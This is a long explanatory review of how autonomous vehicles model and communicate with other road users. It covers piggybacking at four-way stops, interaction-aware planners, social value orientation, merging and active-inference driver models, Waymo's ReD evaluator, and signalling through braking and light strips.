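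Multiplying the number of values gives 5 × 2 × 5 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 400 possible states. Because sensors are noisy, the model assigns a probability to each state and updates it after every observation. It then recommends that the AV stop, edge forward or go. The AV follows the most cautious recommendation from any of its models, so it stops if even one of them recommends stopping.

Keeping the models separate greatly reduces computation. A single model covering the AV and three other cars would have 640,000 states, whereas three separate models have 795 in total after the engineers remove unnecessary states.

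The table includes priority and blocking, the two main elements of piggybacking. But each model covers only the AV and one other car, so neither the red car's model nor the blue car's would record that the red car is blocking the blue one. The blue car's model would show a car with priority waiting at the line, and if its output was to stop, the AV would stop. To represent piggybacking directly, the engineers could add whether somebody else is blocking the other car. That would double the full model to 800 states, which is still small.

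The planner could also use other social findings. Its calculations include the probabilities that another driver kindly gives up priority, cuts the AV off or rolls through the stop sign. Researchers could estimate these from counts in street video without explaining what each driver was thinking.

Wray, Witwicki and Zilberstein tested the planner at six simulated intersections and ran it on a prototype on public roads. In simulation, they compared it with a cautious AV that waited until everyone else had moved at least 15 metres beyond the intersection. Their planner needed less than half as much time in a scene with one car and one pedestrian, but only about 9% less in a scene with two other cars. They do not mention piggybacking, which might have helped in the second scene.

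### When going early is acceptable

Nathanael and Papakostopoulos later studied this kind of behaviour more systematically in *Three Player Interactions in Urban Settings* (2023). They filmed 986 minutes of traffic at an intersection in central Athens, where a street with a stop sign crosses one without. They found 153 episodes in which a vehicle from the street with the stop sign went ahead of one that had the right of way. In 126 of these, a third road user was already affecting the vehicle with the right of way.

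They divided the 126 episodes into four types:

| Type | What the driver, rider or pedestrian does | Episodes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covering | Crosses alongside the road user who is blocking the priority vehicle | 60 |
| Ghost-covering | Uses the gap in front of a priority vehicle that is waiting for something else | 37 |
| Sneaking | Creeps forward and helps to create the block | 18 |
| Piggybacking | Follows closely behind the road user who is blocking | 11 |

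Of the 97 covering and ghost-covering episodes, 79 ended before the original block did, so they delayed nobody. None of the 11 piggybacking episodes did. In four of them, the driver started during the block and delayed the priority vehicle by an average of 1.75 seconds. In the other seven, the driver started after the block had ended, and the delay averaged 3.14 seconds. Following closely also raises the risk of a rear-end collision.

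Nissan's description of piggybacking also fits what Nathanael and Papakostopoulos call covering. The yellow car in the example above is covering, because it crosses beside the red car. The Athens results therefore suggest adding a fifth condition to the rule, requiring that the AV be able to finish crossing before the block ends. Without it, a programmer might produce a car that tailgates others through intersections and makes the next driver wait.

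The evidence comes from a single intersection. Drivers on its priority street had no stop sign, so they had a stronger claim to go first than drivers at a four-way stop. Nathanael and Papakostopoulos judged what was acceptable from how vehicles moved and from their own knowledge of local norms, without asking the drivers. For example, they interpreted a delayed driver edging forward as a complaint.

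An AV also has to cope when other people go ahead of it, and recognising what everyone else is doing is harder than deciding when to piggyback. If a scooter pulls up close beside it, the AV needs to tell whether the rider is using it as cover or driving erratically. If a car with priority stops, the AV has to work out whether the driver is making room for it or for somebody else. It should also keep track of who has already gone, since in one Athens episode four road users crossed ahead of a single vehicle with priority in less than eight seconds.

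### Why most observations did not get through

Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin describe several obstacles together, but they need different remedies.

People's behaviour depends heavily on the situation. Driving at the speed limit may be too fast where children are playing, while on other roads people may expect cars to exceed it. Drivers cross a double yellow line to get round a cyclist or a turning car, and one who won't can block traffic and annoy everyone behind. The weather, the time of day or a farmers' market can also change what is appropriate. Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin call this in some ways the opposite of algorithmic behaviour. Engineers cannot list every combination of circumstances in advance.

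Behaviour still follows patterns. Cefkin told Semiconductor Engineering that people at intersections break the rules "in a similar manner all the time". Piggybacking could be programmed because it is a regular exception that depends on only a few features of the situation. Social scientists could look for other such exceptions without describing all of traffic.

The software also lacked categories that people use without thinking. To slow down for playing children, it had to recognise that they were children and that they were playing. Better perception can reduce this problem, but somebody still has to decide that it is worth detecting whether people are "playing" or "together".

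Formal models can lose what made an observation important even when the software detects the right things. Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin say that such models quickly become a "watered-down representation" of the social world. This objection has limited force, because every model leaves things out and a car does not need to understand everything about a pedestrian. The loss matters when it changes what the car should do. It is therefore serious to leave out that the two women were consulting each other, but probably not to leave out where they were going.

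The last obstacle was how the laboratory divided the work. The engineers tended to set observations aside as interesting but irrelevant unless the social scientists could turn them into diagrams. But the social scientists had little training in formal models and could not write useful ones without knowing in detail which actions the software could recognise. This was probably the easiest problem to fix. An up-to-date list of the software's categories would have shown the social scientists which findings could be added to the software immediately and which needed new work on perception.

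### The case for learning from data

An engineer could object that much of this effort is unnecessary if the car learns from recordings, because nobody then has to define a group or write a rule for piggybacking. With enough examples, a model might learn that people standing together often set off together, or that a person stepping out beside a driver's door usually stays close to the car. Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin assumed that engineers had to specify in advance how the car should act, which is much less true of the learned driving systems that now dominate.

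They anticipated the objection in a note. They concede that machine learning may make the engineering a little easier but say that it is not the same as using judgment, citing *Computers, Minds and Conduct*, a 1995 book by Button, Coulter, Lee and Sharrock. They mean the kind of judgment that traffic rules demand from drivers, such as deciding which car reached a four-way stop first.

The reply is too brief to settle the matter. Even if a learned model has no judgment in the philosophical sense, it may still correctly predict that the two women will stay where they are, which is what the AV needs. Experiments are needed to show whether such models do capture social behaviour.

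However, a model that learns by imitation copies bad driving as well as good. Training examples from the Athens traffic would include drivers who crossed without delaying anyone, but also drivers who forced their way through after the block had ended. The social scientists would then work on choosing and labelling examples, and for that a detailed description of an encounter may be more useful than a diagram.

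### What became of the group and its ideas

The group's most visible early product was the Intention Indicator, a light strip that showed what the car was about to do. It appeared on a Nissan concept car in October 2015. The social scientists also kept telling engineers that a car's movement communicates something to other people, which was not the engineers' first concern when programming that movement.

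That idea appears in a patent application filed in June 2018, with Cefkin as one of four inventors. *Orientation-Adjust Actions for Autonomous Vehicle Operational Management* (Wray, Witwicki and colleagues, 2020) describes what an AV should do when it is too unsure who has the right of way. The AV moves at a limited speed toward the point where it might have to yield, slows, and stops if it reaches that point. Once it is sure enough, it chooses to proceed or stop.

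The manoeuvre can help the AV see past an obstruction or find out what another road user will do. It can also show others what the AV will do next, through its direction or speed, although people nearby could find the AV's edging forward as ambiguous as a human driver's. The patent application is the clearest sign that the group's thinking reached the design of the planner, but it does not show that Nissan used the idea on the road.

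The group also studied how people using self-driving cars experience autonomy, in *Autonomous Individuals in Autonomous Vehicles* (Stayton, Cefkin and Zhang, 2017). EPIC's *Melissa Cefkin* page lists a later paper by Stayton and Cefkin on a city transit system.

The original problem was still unsolved in 2018. In a February talk, *A social science perspective on Artificial Intelligence*, Vinkhuyzen (2018) said that a pedestrian assumes the driver is sober and paying attention, can see that she wants to cross, and can see that she has seen him. Vinkhuyzen concluded that human interaction "remains a formidable challenge" for self-driving cars.

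Later that year, Sierhuis showed an industry audience a 20-second video of people negotiating a four-way stop in California with nods and gestures, as an example of a situation that a car's own AI might not readily solve (WardsAuto, 2018). He proposed that remote human operators send the car a new plan, which it would carry out itself. That could work well when construction blocks a road, but at a four-way stop, people may have settled who goes first before an operator has understood the scene.

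Cefkin started and led Nissan's Human Systems Lab and later worked on vehicle behaviour at Waymo as a user experience researcher, according to the biography for her talk *The Social Lives of Robots on Roads*. Santa Clara Magazine's *Moral Dilemmas on Wheels* reports that by 2025 she was teaching engineering students and consulting on AVs. Vinkhuyzen later wrote *The Halting problem* with Brown and Broth. Stockholm University's *AI in motion* project, from the same research community, planned to film test vehicles at Nissan's American laboratory.

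Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin report that the engineers were eager to program piggybacking, but not that a Nissan car ever did it in traffic. The Waymo that accelerated alongside the vehicle beside it at a San Francisco four-way stop in 2025 may have been covering in the Athens sense, whether it followed a written rule or had learned the move from human drivers.

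## Models of other people inside the driving software

A rule for piggybacking covers one kind of manoeuvre at an intersection. For a more general approach, many researchers have tried to give the planner a model of how other people decide what to do, so that it can work out when to go and when to wait.

A planner might need a model of how other drivers react in order to change lanes in heavy traffic. In the classical design, the software predicts where the cars in the next lane will go and then plans a path around them. If it predicts that they will all hold their speed, it finds no gap, and the AV waits for the road to clear. Human drivers get in because they expect somebody to brake once they start moving over. An interaction-aware controller accounts for such reactions when it plans.

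### Planning around a person's reaction

*Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) describes an early AV controller that includes a model of a human driver. The controller needs one score for the AV's goals and another for the human driver's. Engineers can choose the AV's score, but they have to learn the human driver's from the way people drive.

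The researchers describe the driver's reward at any moment with five features: her distance from the edges of the road, her position in the lane, her speed relative to the limit, whether her car is pointing along the road, and how close she is to the AV. They multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results, which gives the reward w · f, where f is the list of features and w is the list of weights.

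To find the weights, they recorded one person driving in a simulator among computer-controlled cars. They then used inverse reinforcement learning, which works back from behaviour to a reward that would explain it. The method assumes that people usually, but not always, choose plans that score well:

P(h | x, a) ∝ exp(Rₕ(x, a, h))

Under this formula, a plan that scores one point higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely. The best weights are the ones that make the recorded driving most probable. With those in hand, the controller solves two problems, one inside the other:

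ĥ(x, a) = argmax over h of Rₕ(x, a, h)

â = argmax over a of Rₐ(x, a, ĥ(x, a))

| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| x | The current positions, headings and speeds of both cars |
| a | A plan for the AV: its steering and acceleration over the next few moments |
| h | A plan for the human driver over the same period |
| P(h \| x, a) | The probability that she follows plan h, given x and a |
| Rₕ, Rₐ | The human driver's and the AV's total reward over that period |
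| ĥ(x, a) | Her predicted best response if the AV follows plan a |
| â | The plan the AV chooses |
| argmax | "The option that gives the highest value of" |

The first equation predicts how she will respond to any plan the AV might try. The second picks the plan with the best outcome for the AV, given that response. If a plan moves the AV into her lane, the software predicts that she will brake, because she puts more weight on avoiding a collision than on speed. The gap she opens then counts in the plan's favour.

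The software searches for â by making small changes to a plan and checking whether the score improves. Each change has a direct effect, such as bringing the AV closer to its target lane, and an indirect effect through the other driver's response. A planner that treats that driver as a moving obstacle counts only the direct effect. The AV carries out the first step of the plan, observes the road again and replans, so it can correct a wrong prediction a moment later.

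The controller produced some recognisable driving behaviour. It merged in front of a human driver to make her slow down, backed up slightly at an intersection to get her to go first, and blocked two lanes so that she would move into a third. Nobody had programmed these manoeuvres as signals, but in some scenarios the researchers rewarded the AV for the effect itself. To make it slow the driver down, for example, they added a penalty that grew with the square of her speed.

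Ten licensed drivers then drove alongside the AV in a simple simulator that showed the road from above. They slowed down, changed lanes or crossed first as the AV had planned, though they did not follow the predictions exactly. The result suggests that a crude model, learned from one driver, can be enough to influence other people's driving in a chosen way. It is weaker evidence that the model predicts what people do when the AV is not influencing them, and it does not show what they thought of driving alongside it.

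### Probing a driver to see how she reacts

Because one set of weights cannot describe everybody, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, have the AV estimate what type of driver it has encountered. The AV keeps a probability for each of a few types, such as attentive and distracted, and updates these probabilities after every action it observes.

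Suppose the AV starts with a 50% probability that the driver in the next lane is attentive and a 50% probability that she is distracted. It then nudges towards her lane, which would make an attentive driver brake nine times in ten and a distracted one twice in ten. The probability that she is attentive rises to 82% if she brakes and falls to 11% if she does not. If the AV had stayed in the middle of its lane, neither type of driver would have had a reason to brake, so the AV would have gained no information about which type she is.

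The planner therefore gets an extra reward for actions that reduce its uncertainty. With this reward, the simulated AV inched into intersections and nudged towards occupied lanes, and it identified drivers more accurately than an AV that only watched.

On a real street, though, interaction analysts would expect the other driver to take the nudge as a claim on the space in front of her. A car that nudges, registers her reaction and moves back has made that claim and then dropped it. The family at the kerb in *The Halting problem* ran into something similar. The controller models how the other driver reacts to a movement but not what she thinks the movement means.

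### Two objections to the controller

The controller also assumes that the other driver already knows the AV's plan. Sadigh's *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes this as a leader–follower game, in which the AV moves and the human responds. A full game, in which each side reasons about the other, would take far too much computation, and the researchers doubted that people solve games while driving. Zhao, Sun and Wang's *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) offers some support for that doubt, citing economic experiments in which most people reason no more than about two steps ahead of someone acting on reflex. However, the leader–follower model leaves out drivers who try to influence the AV, for example by speeding up to close a gap.

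The other objection is that such planners can make AVs discourteous. *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018) points out that the controller maximises the AV's own reward, although people often slow down to let others in. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) warns that planners of this type were starting to make cars more aggressive. An AV that predicts another driver will brake has a reason to cut in front. The latter paper proposes adding a term for courtesy, and reports that the term also helped explain how people drove in one set of recorded highway traffic.

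### Social value orientation

Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, took a measure of consideration for others from psychology. Social value orientation (SVO) is an angle that expresses how much weight a person gives to someone else's outcome relative to her own:

utility = cos(angle) × own reward + sin(angle) × other's reward

At 0° only her own reward counts, at 45° her reward and the other person's count equally, and at 90° only the other person's counts. Below 0°, she prefers the other person to do badly.

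In one example, an AV is merging onto a highway just as another car reaches the same spot. Going first would save the AV 2 seconds and delay the other driver by 3, while yielding has a utility of zero. The utility of going first is 2 × cos(angle) − 3 × sin(angle), where the angle sets how the AV weighs its own time against the other driver's. The AV goes first if the result is above zero.

| Angle | Label | Utility of going first | What the AV does |
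| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −45° | Competitive | 3.5 | Goes |
| 0° | Egoistic | 2.0 | Goes |
| 20° | | 0.9 | Goes |
| 34° | | About 0 | Either |
| 45° | Prosocial | −0.7 | Yields |
| 90° | Altruistic | −3.0 | Yields |

The AV switches between going first and yielding at an angle of 33.7°, where the tangent equals 2/3. A prosocial AV yields because going first would add one second to the total delay.

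The choice depends at least as much on the two rewards as on the angle. A driver who piggybacks at a four-way stop leaves the blocked driver no worse off, so the AV would go at any angle below 90°. To get this right, the software has to detect that the other car is blocked, which the Nissan engineers would also have had to program.

The formula also has no term for whose turn it is. If the AV in the example had arrived first at a four-way stop, a setting of 45° would still make it give way to anyone who stood to lose more time. Engineers could add a penalty for taking or refusing a turn wrongly, but they would then have to decide how many seconds a turn is worth. Street observations, such as the delays measured in Athens, could help them set that value.

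Schwarting and colleagues use the formula in a game where both drivers choose their actions. The software looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of plans where neither driver could do better by changing only her own. In an unprotected left turn, where the AV must cross an oncoming car's path, the AV waits if the oncoming driver is egoistic and keeps going, but can turn if she is prosocial and brakes.

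Somebody also has to set the AV's own angle. Schwarting and colleagues suggest that the user could choose it, or that it could change with the situation, such as becoming more competitive during a merge. Letting the user choose seems hard to defend, because the people disadvantaged by an egoistic setting are outside the car.

### Reading a preference from a trajectory

An AV has to infer other drivers' social value orientation angles from how they move, since it cannot give them a questionnaire. Schwarting and colleagues predict a path for each of several candidate angles and compare it with the path the driver actually takes. The closer the match, the more likely the angle. If an oncoming car starts to brake, the braking path fits better and the estimate moves towards prosocial.

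They tested the predictions on 92 merges recorded on US Highway 101 in California, all between human drivers. They measured error as the squared difference between predicted and actual relative positions, and scaled it so that a model that treats each driver separately has an error of 1.

| Prediction method | Error |
| --- | --- |
| Each driver separately | 1.000 |
| Game between egoistic drivers | 0.947 |
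| Game with the best fixed angle | 0.821 |
| Game with an angle estimated during the merge | 0.753 |

The last method cut the error by about 25%. Roughly half of that improvement came from no longer assuming that everyone is selfish, and the game alone contributed much less. This is fairly good evidence that consideration for others matters when predicting a merge. It does not show that an AV using the method would merge well, because the researchers tested the control side only in simulation. In VentureBeat's *MIT's AI scores driver egotism to make autonomous vehicles more assertive* (2019), they said the system was not yet robust enough for public roads. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) describes a later controller for meeting pedestrians. It kept the angle but avoided the game, on the grounds that finding the equilibrium requires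 long, complex computations.

It is less clear that the estimated angle measures personality. Psychologists measure SVO by asking people to divide rewards between themselves and someone else. By that measure, about half of people are prosocial and about 40% individualistic. On the highway, merging drivers were estimated to be more competitive than the drivers already in the lane. They are unlikely to be more selfish by nature, but they have to get in before their lane ends, so the angle probably reflects the situation as well as the person.

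Zhao and colleagues found something similar in recordings of unprotected left turns, where drivers turning left and drivers going straight showed different patterns of preference. They also objected that SVO requires every reward to belong either to the driver or to the other person, although avoiding a collision benefits both.

They therefore divide rewards differently. A driver's individual reward depends only on her own movement: she gains by making progress along her route and loses by straying from it. The group reward depends on both drivers, through how close their planned paths bring them and how soon. An angle between −90° and 90°, which they call the Interaction Preference Value, then sets the balance:

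utility = cos(angle) × individual reward + sin(angle) × group reward

The formula first rescales both rewards to make them comparable. To estimate the angle from a trajectory, Zhao and colleagues assume that all drivers want the same things and differ only in how they balance the two rewards. They use inverse reinforcement learning to set the model's other parameters from the recorded traffic, then find the angle that accounts for each driver's path. The angle can change during the encounter. Anything else that made a driver slow down, such as poor visibility or a child in the back seat, will therefore be mistaken for cooperativeness.

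Zhao and colleagues also found that drivers sometimes use competitive moves to help everyone coordinate. In their example, a car with priority slows to let another one turn. If the turning driver politely waits, both cars stand still. If she speeds up and takes the gap, she counts as selfish under the formula, but she does what the other driver wanted. An AV that is always set to be prosocial could get stuck like this, as the AVs that Brown and colleagues filmed did. Zhao and colleagues also mention a worry that people might learn to bully AVs that always give way.

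### A merging model with risk and communication

In all these models, drivers maximise something, as they do in Wang and colleagues' definition of social interaction. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2024), in *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior*, argue that merging drivers are not rational in this sense. They also object that interaction-aware controllers model the human as responding to the AV, when each influences the other.

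In their model, a driver does not search for the best possible outcome. She keeps to her plan until it feels too risky:

1. She has a plan for her own speed over the next few seconds.
2. She forms a belief about where the other car will be, based on its position, speed and acceleration. If it has been driving erratically, her belief is less certain.
3. Her perceived risk is the probability that her plan and the other car's movement will lead to a collision.
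4. If the risk passes her upper threshold, she changes her plan. If it stays below a lower threshold for a while, she returns to comfortable driving.

The other driver goes through the same steps. When one brakes, the other sees it and becomes less worried, so the movement works as communication. Traffic rules and customs shift the thresholds. Two drivers may see the same danger, but the one behind is usually responsible for acting, so she reacts at a lower level of risk. The thresholds are a fairly natural place for social scientists to add findings. For example, if people at a certain type of junction expect the merging driver to give way, her threshold should be lower there.

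The data came from nine pairs of people in a coupled simulator, which puts two drivers in the same virtual scene. Their cars approached a point where two roads joined and would collide unless at least one driver changed speed. The drivers could accelerate and brake but not steer, and neither had right of way. They sat in the same room but could not see each other or talk, so they had to work out who would go first through the movement of their cars.

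Each pair completed 110 trials, 990 in all. Siebinga and colleagues fitted risk thresholds to each of the 18 drivers, and the effect of rules and customs to the data as a whole. They then ran the model through the same 990 trials. The model reproduced who went first, how much room the cars left, and how people held one acceleration for a while before switching to another. The human drivers had 28 collisions and the simulated drivers had 29. The researchers left these collisions out of the main comparison.

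This is an impressive match for such a simple model, and it covers decisions, safety margins and pedal use. But the researchers tested the model on the same people they had fitted it to, so the results do not show how well it would predict other people. On average, the model took 2.6 seconds to simulate 14.2 seconds of driving. That is fast enough to simulate one encounter, but an AV might need to compare many possible plans several times a second.

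### Surprise as a reason to act

In *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025) at Waymo and Delft University of Technology applied active inference, a theory from neuroscience, to drivers in sudden danger. The theory proposes that people act to minimise surprise, which includes both the unexpected and the unwanted.

Suppose an oncoming car swerves into the driver's lane. The model receives only what the driver could see, including how fast the other car's image grows on her retina, and it ignores growth too slow for her to notice. It generates many possible paths for the other car. At first it favours paths that follow the norms of the road, because a driver who treated every possible swerve as likely would never get past an oncoming car. Once the other car breaks a norm, the model no longer favours those paths.

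Surprise builds up while the driver keeps to her original plan. When it passes a threshold, she makes a new plan by comparing a limited number of options. The model also includes the 0.2 seconds it takes to move a foot between the pedals.

Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model's parameters by hand to match human behaviour in two situations. In the first, the car in front brakes suddenly, and the human data came from earlier findings on reaction times and braking in simulator, field and real-world studies. In the second, an oncoming car cuts across the lane, and the human data came from a British driving simulator. They then tested the model with the same parameters on a third situation, from a Canadian simulator study, in which a car turns right into the driver's path without yielding. The model closely reproduced human reactions in all three.

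The third test is stronger than anything Siebinga and colleagues did, because the researchers had not adjusted the model to that situation. But the other car never reacts to the driver, so the model describes how people avoid someone who is already doing the wrong thing, not how they settle who goes first. The researchers also chose the norm for each situation themselves, such as keeping to one's lane or yielding to traffic with priority. An anthropologist could supply better or more local norms, but someone would still have to express each one as a probability.

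*Emotion in an active inference model of human driving* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to calculate a version of emotion with two parts, valence and arousal. Valence, how good or bad the driver feels, compares how things are going with how she expected them to go. Arousal, how alert or agitated she is, depends on how uncertain she is about whether there will be a collision. Uncertainty about the other car's position would not have worked as the measure, because drivers see nearby cars more precisely, so the simulated driver would have been calmest when a car was about to hit her.

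They ran 128 simulations of each of two situations, and the other driver behaved properly in half of the runs. In one situation, the modelled driver approached an intersection on the priority road. She stayed calm if the other car braked as it should, but if it kept coming, her arousal rose and her valence fell until she gave up her priority and braked.

The researchers compared these patterns only with reports in earlier literature and did not measure anyone's feelings. The formula also implies, oddly, that if the driver became certain she was about to crash, her uncertainty, and with it her arousal, would drop to zero. For now, the work is more useful for describing how an encounter might feel than as evidence of how it does feel. A planner could eventually use something like it to prefer manoeuvres that don't alarm people, even when there is no danger of a crash.

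### ReD, Waymo's virtual driver

In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced ReD (Reference Driver), a virtual driver based on this research with Delft. The company uses it to judge how well its cars avoid collisions. Engineers can put ReD into a simulated version of a dangerous situation and compare what it does with what the Waymo software did.

ReD builds on an earlier Waymo model called NIEON, which represents an unimpaired driver who is always watching the conflict. Waymo acknowledged that no human driver is this consistently attentive. NIEON mainly models when a person would react, and it inherits whatever the Waymo car had been doing before the conflict began. ReD also chooses between braking, swerving and doing both, and it can slow down early to avoid a conflict. Waymo says ReD could run on thousands of scenarios because it needs no hand-written rules or human labels.

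ReD is the clearest example of an AV company using a model of human behaviour to judge its software. However, it evaluates the car's driving and is not part of the planner, and it measures only collision avoidance. It would not capture the problem if an AV stopped for 11 seconds beside a waiting family, because there would be no collision to avoid until the car moved off.

Schumann and colleagues fitted their model to what ordinary people did in simulators and on the road. Waymo describes ReD as a careful and competent driver, but does not explain in its announcement how it got from ordinary driving to that standard. The company has released the research code under a non-commercial licence, so academic researchers can check how the model behaves when its settings change.

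Waymo also says that the approach could extend to ordinary interactions between road users. That would be valuable for simulation, where the AV needs realistic people to interact with. To test behaviour at a four-way stop, however, the model would have to include another driver who responds to the AV, and it would need data on people negotiating with each other rather than trying to avoid a crash.

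### Checking whether the models are right

A controller can succeed in a demonstration even if its model of people is poor. Simulated drivers often follow the same model that the AV uses to predict them, so the predictions will look accurate.

*A Human Factors Approach to Validating Driver Models for Interaction-aware Automated Vehicles* (2022), by Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, argues that researchers should test the driver model separately, against natural driving. Their method first checks whether the model predicts the right manoeuvre, such as changing lanes or staying put, and then whether it carries out the manoeuvre as a person would. They tried it on a model learned by inverse reinforcement learning, which they had replicated from an existing controller. The model predicted the right manoeuvre only 40% of the time.

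That figure applies to one model, and it does not mean that all such controllers fail, since an AV that replans constantly can tolerate many wrong predictions. But it does show why a controller's success with a simulated driver is little evidence of how it will perform with real ones. By the same standard, the merging model that Siebinga and colleagues published two years later still needs to be tested on natural traffic.

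*Are socially-aware trajectory prediction models really socially-aware?* (Saadatnejad et al., 2022) looks for a different fault in neural networks that predict where people will walk and are supposed to take account of others nearby. The researchers made small, carefully chosen changes to the recorded paths that the networks received as input. The networks then predicted that people would walk into each other.

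Real pedestrians would still avoid each other if one of them started a few centimetres to the left. The result suggests that the networks had learned patterns that usually accompany avoidance, but had not reliably learned to avoid. The researchers deliberately searched for the worst cases, so the study does not show how often the networks would fail in ordinary use. Training on the altered examples made the networks better at keeping people apart, so the weakness was partly fixable.

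### What learned driving has picked up

Engineers don't have to write a reward with five features or choose an angle for the end-to-end systems that now dominate, so these systems are a test of the argument that a car can learn social behaviour from recordings.

*Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes an intermediate step. The planner, developed at Motional, proposes a varied set of paths, removes unsafe ones with a simple filter that people can inspect, and scores the rest with a learned model. It drove a real car in dense city traffic. The learned model still serves as Rₐ in the earlier equations, but engineers train it on driving data instead of specifying every consideration by hand.

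Good driving in dense traffic is evidence that a system has learned something about other people, but it is harder to tell what it has learned. Developers often score predictions by the average distance between the predicted and actual paths, which can hide social mistakes. In the first second at a four-way stop, the paths of a driver taking her turn and one who is only creeping forward may differ by less than a metre. Mistaking one for the other therefore adds little to the average error, although the difference decides who goes first.

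In *Beyond RMSE*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues examined machine-learned models as a psychologist might examine people. They identified habits in recorded highway traffic and checked whether three models showed them too. All three captured how speed and position affect who goes first at a merge, which follows largely from the geometry of the situation. They had more trouble with the courtesy of changing lanes to make room for someone joining the highway.

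Those models are older and smaller than the systems on the road in 2026, so their failures may no longer apply. Most public evidence about the newer systems comes from observing them on the street. Waymo's cars have become more assertive in San Francisco, but confusion at four-way stops continues, which suggests that the newer systems have learned more about judging gaps than about taking turns.

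More data of the same kind may not fix this. Schumann and colleagues point out that recordings contain few dangerous situations, and the same must be true of many unusual social situations. Recordings of human drivers also cannot show how people respond to a car with nobody in it, so companies have to learn that from their own fleets.

Researchers also disagree about whether prediction is enough. Siebinga and colleagues quote an argument by Brown and colleagues that designers need an understanding of communication "beyond statistical regularity". That seems too strong for driving itself, where a correct prediction is usually enough. The argument is stronger when something goes wrong, because engineers then need to know which cue the network missed. Schumann and colleagues present active inference as a middle way, more general than older psychological models and easier to interpret than a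 neural network.

Developers could find out more by testing learned systems with pairs of scenes that differ in one social detail. For example, an AV could approach the same four-way stop twice, once when someone crossing is blocking the car that should go first and once when that car is free to move. A system that has learned piggybacking should go early only when the other car is blocked. In another pair, a woman could stop at the edge of the road, alone in one scene and looking where her companion is pointing in the other. If the prediction stays the same, the network is probably not using the fact that they are together. Social scientists already have the clips to build such pairs and would not need to turn them into state-transition diagrams first.

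## How the car tells others what it will do

A planner that predicts other people well can still leave them guessing about the AV, because they cannot see the path it has chosen.

### Movement as a signal

Risto, Emmenegger and colleagues (2017), including Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin of Nissan, watched people at busy urban intersections. They concluded in *Human-Vehicle Interfaces* that drivers and pedestrians coordinate largely through movement. They singled out movement gestures, which a driver makes specifically to communicate. Other people understand these gestures from their setting, including the road layout, the traffic and local culture.

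Stopping short to leave others a gap is one way a driver can signal what the car will do. De Winter and Dodou (2022), in *External human–machine interfaces*, cite Risto and colleagues for the idea that an AV could do the same. Research reviewed in *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) found that pedestrians felt comfortable and started crossing quickly when a car slowed early and braked lightly.

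Creeping forward is ambiguous even when a human driver does it, and with an AV it can also be unclear whether a person or software is responsible. De Winter and Dodou describe a study in which pedestrians could attribute an AV's creeping either to a driver's mistake or to software imitating a human.

An engineer can make a planner produce these cues on purpose. The planner already ranks possible paths by a score, and the engineer can add a term for legibility, which is how accurately and confidently an observer can infer what a vehicle will do next. For a car that has decided to yield, a simple version would be:

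score = −delay − discomfort + weight × P(yield | movement so far)

The last term is the probability that a watching pedestrian would assign to the AV yielding, judging only by its movement up to that moment. This planner is therefore rewarded for helping a pedestrian learn about the AV, whereas the probing planner described earlier was rewarded for learning about another driver.

The effect is easiest to see in how a car brakes. In *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?* (2024), Lee, Sidorov and colleagues put 30 people in virtual reality at the edge of a single-lane road. A car approached at 30 mph and began to brake when it was 40 metres away. Sometimes it braked at 2.43 metres per second squared to yield, stopping 3 metres before the pedestrian's crossing path. At other times it braked at 1.52 metres per second squared, slowing only to join a queue at a red light further on.

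The first two columns of speeds below are calculated from those figures. The third is an invented illustration in which the car brakes at the same rate of 2.43 but starts at 60 metres, slows to 15 mph by about 32 metres, and then eases off the brake.

| Distance from crossing path | Slowing for the red light | Ordinary stop | Early stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 m | 30 mph | 30 mph | 30 mph |
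| 50 m | 30 mph | 30 mph | 26 mph |
| 40 m | 30 mph | 30 mph | 20 mph |
| 30 m | 27 mph | 26 mph | 14 mph |
| 20 m | 24 mph | 20 mph | 11 mph |
| 10 m | 21 mph | 13 mph | 7 mph |
| 3 m | 18 mph | Stopped | Stopped |

At 30 metres, the car's speed in an ordinary stop differs by less than 2 mph from its speed when slowing for the red light, which few people could judge by eye. With the early stop, the difference is about 13 mph. But the early stop takes longer, with the car needing about 11.5 seconds to cover the last 57 metres instead of 7. The car may recover some of that time if the pedestrian crosses sooner and it never has to stop completely, though drivers behind it may still object.

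The planner cannot signal too early, because people have to be able to see the signal. In *Hacking Nonverbal Communication Between Pedestrians and Vehicles in Virtual Reality* (2019), participants said after each encounter whether the car had been speeding up, slowing down or holding its speed. When the car was fast and far away, most answered "constant speed" regardless of what it had done. They were much more accurate at low speeds. In the early stop above, a pedestrian might therefore miss the braking at 60 metres and notice only that the car is oddly slow at 30 metres.

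Lee and colleagues found that, without any external signal, people could partly tell whether a car was yielding or slowing for the light. While the car was between 39 and 6 metres away, participants started to cross in 21% of trials when it was yielding and 11% when it was slowing for the light. In more than 40% of trials, however, they had already set off by then, as soon as the gap opened and before they could have learned much from the braking.

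Movements that people do not already use are less promising. De Winter and Dodou report an experiment by Sripada and colleagues (2021), who showed 1,104 participants animations of a car that shifted sideways in its lane to signal that it would stop. A shift towards the pedestrian made participants slightly more likely to expect a stop, but few understood it as a signal. Many thought the car was avoiding them or was malfunctioning.

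### Nissan's Intention Indicator

The social scientists at Nissan also tried a signal that did not depend on movement. The idea came from an exchange they had filmed at a four-way stop. A woman held her partner back and waved a driver on, but the driver waved the couple on instead, and the couple crossed. Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin wanted the AV to be able to take part in exchanges like this.

Their first idea was a light strip, visible from the front and side, that would change its signal as the encounter developed. The strip would serve the same purpose as a driver's wave or look, and the car would adjust its plans based on how people responded.

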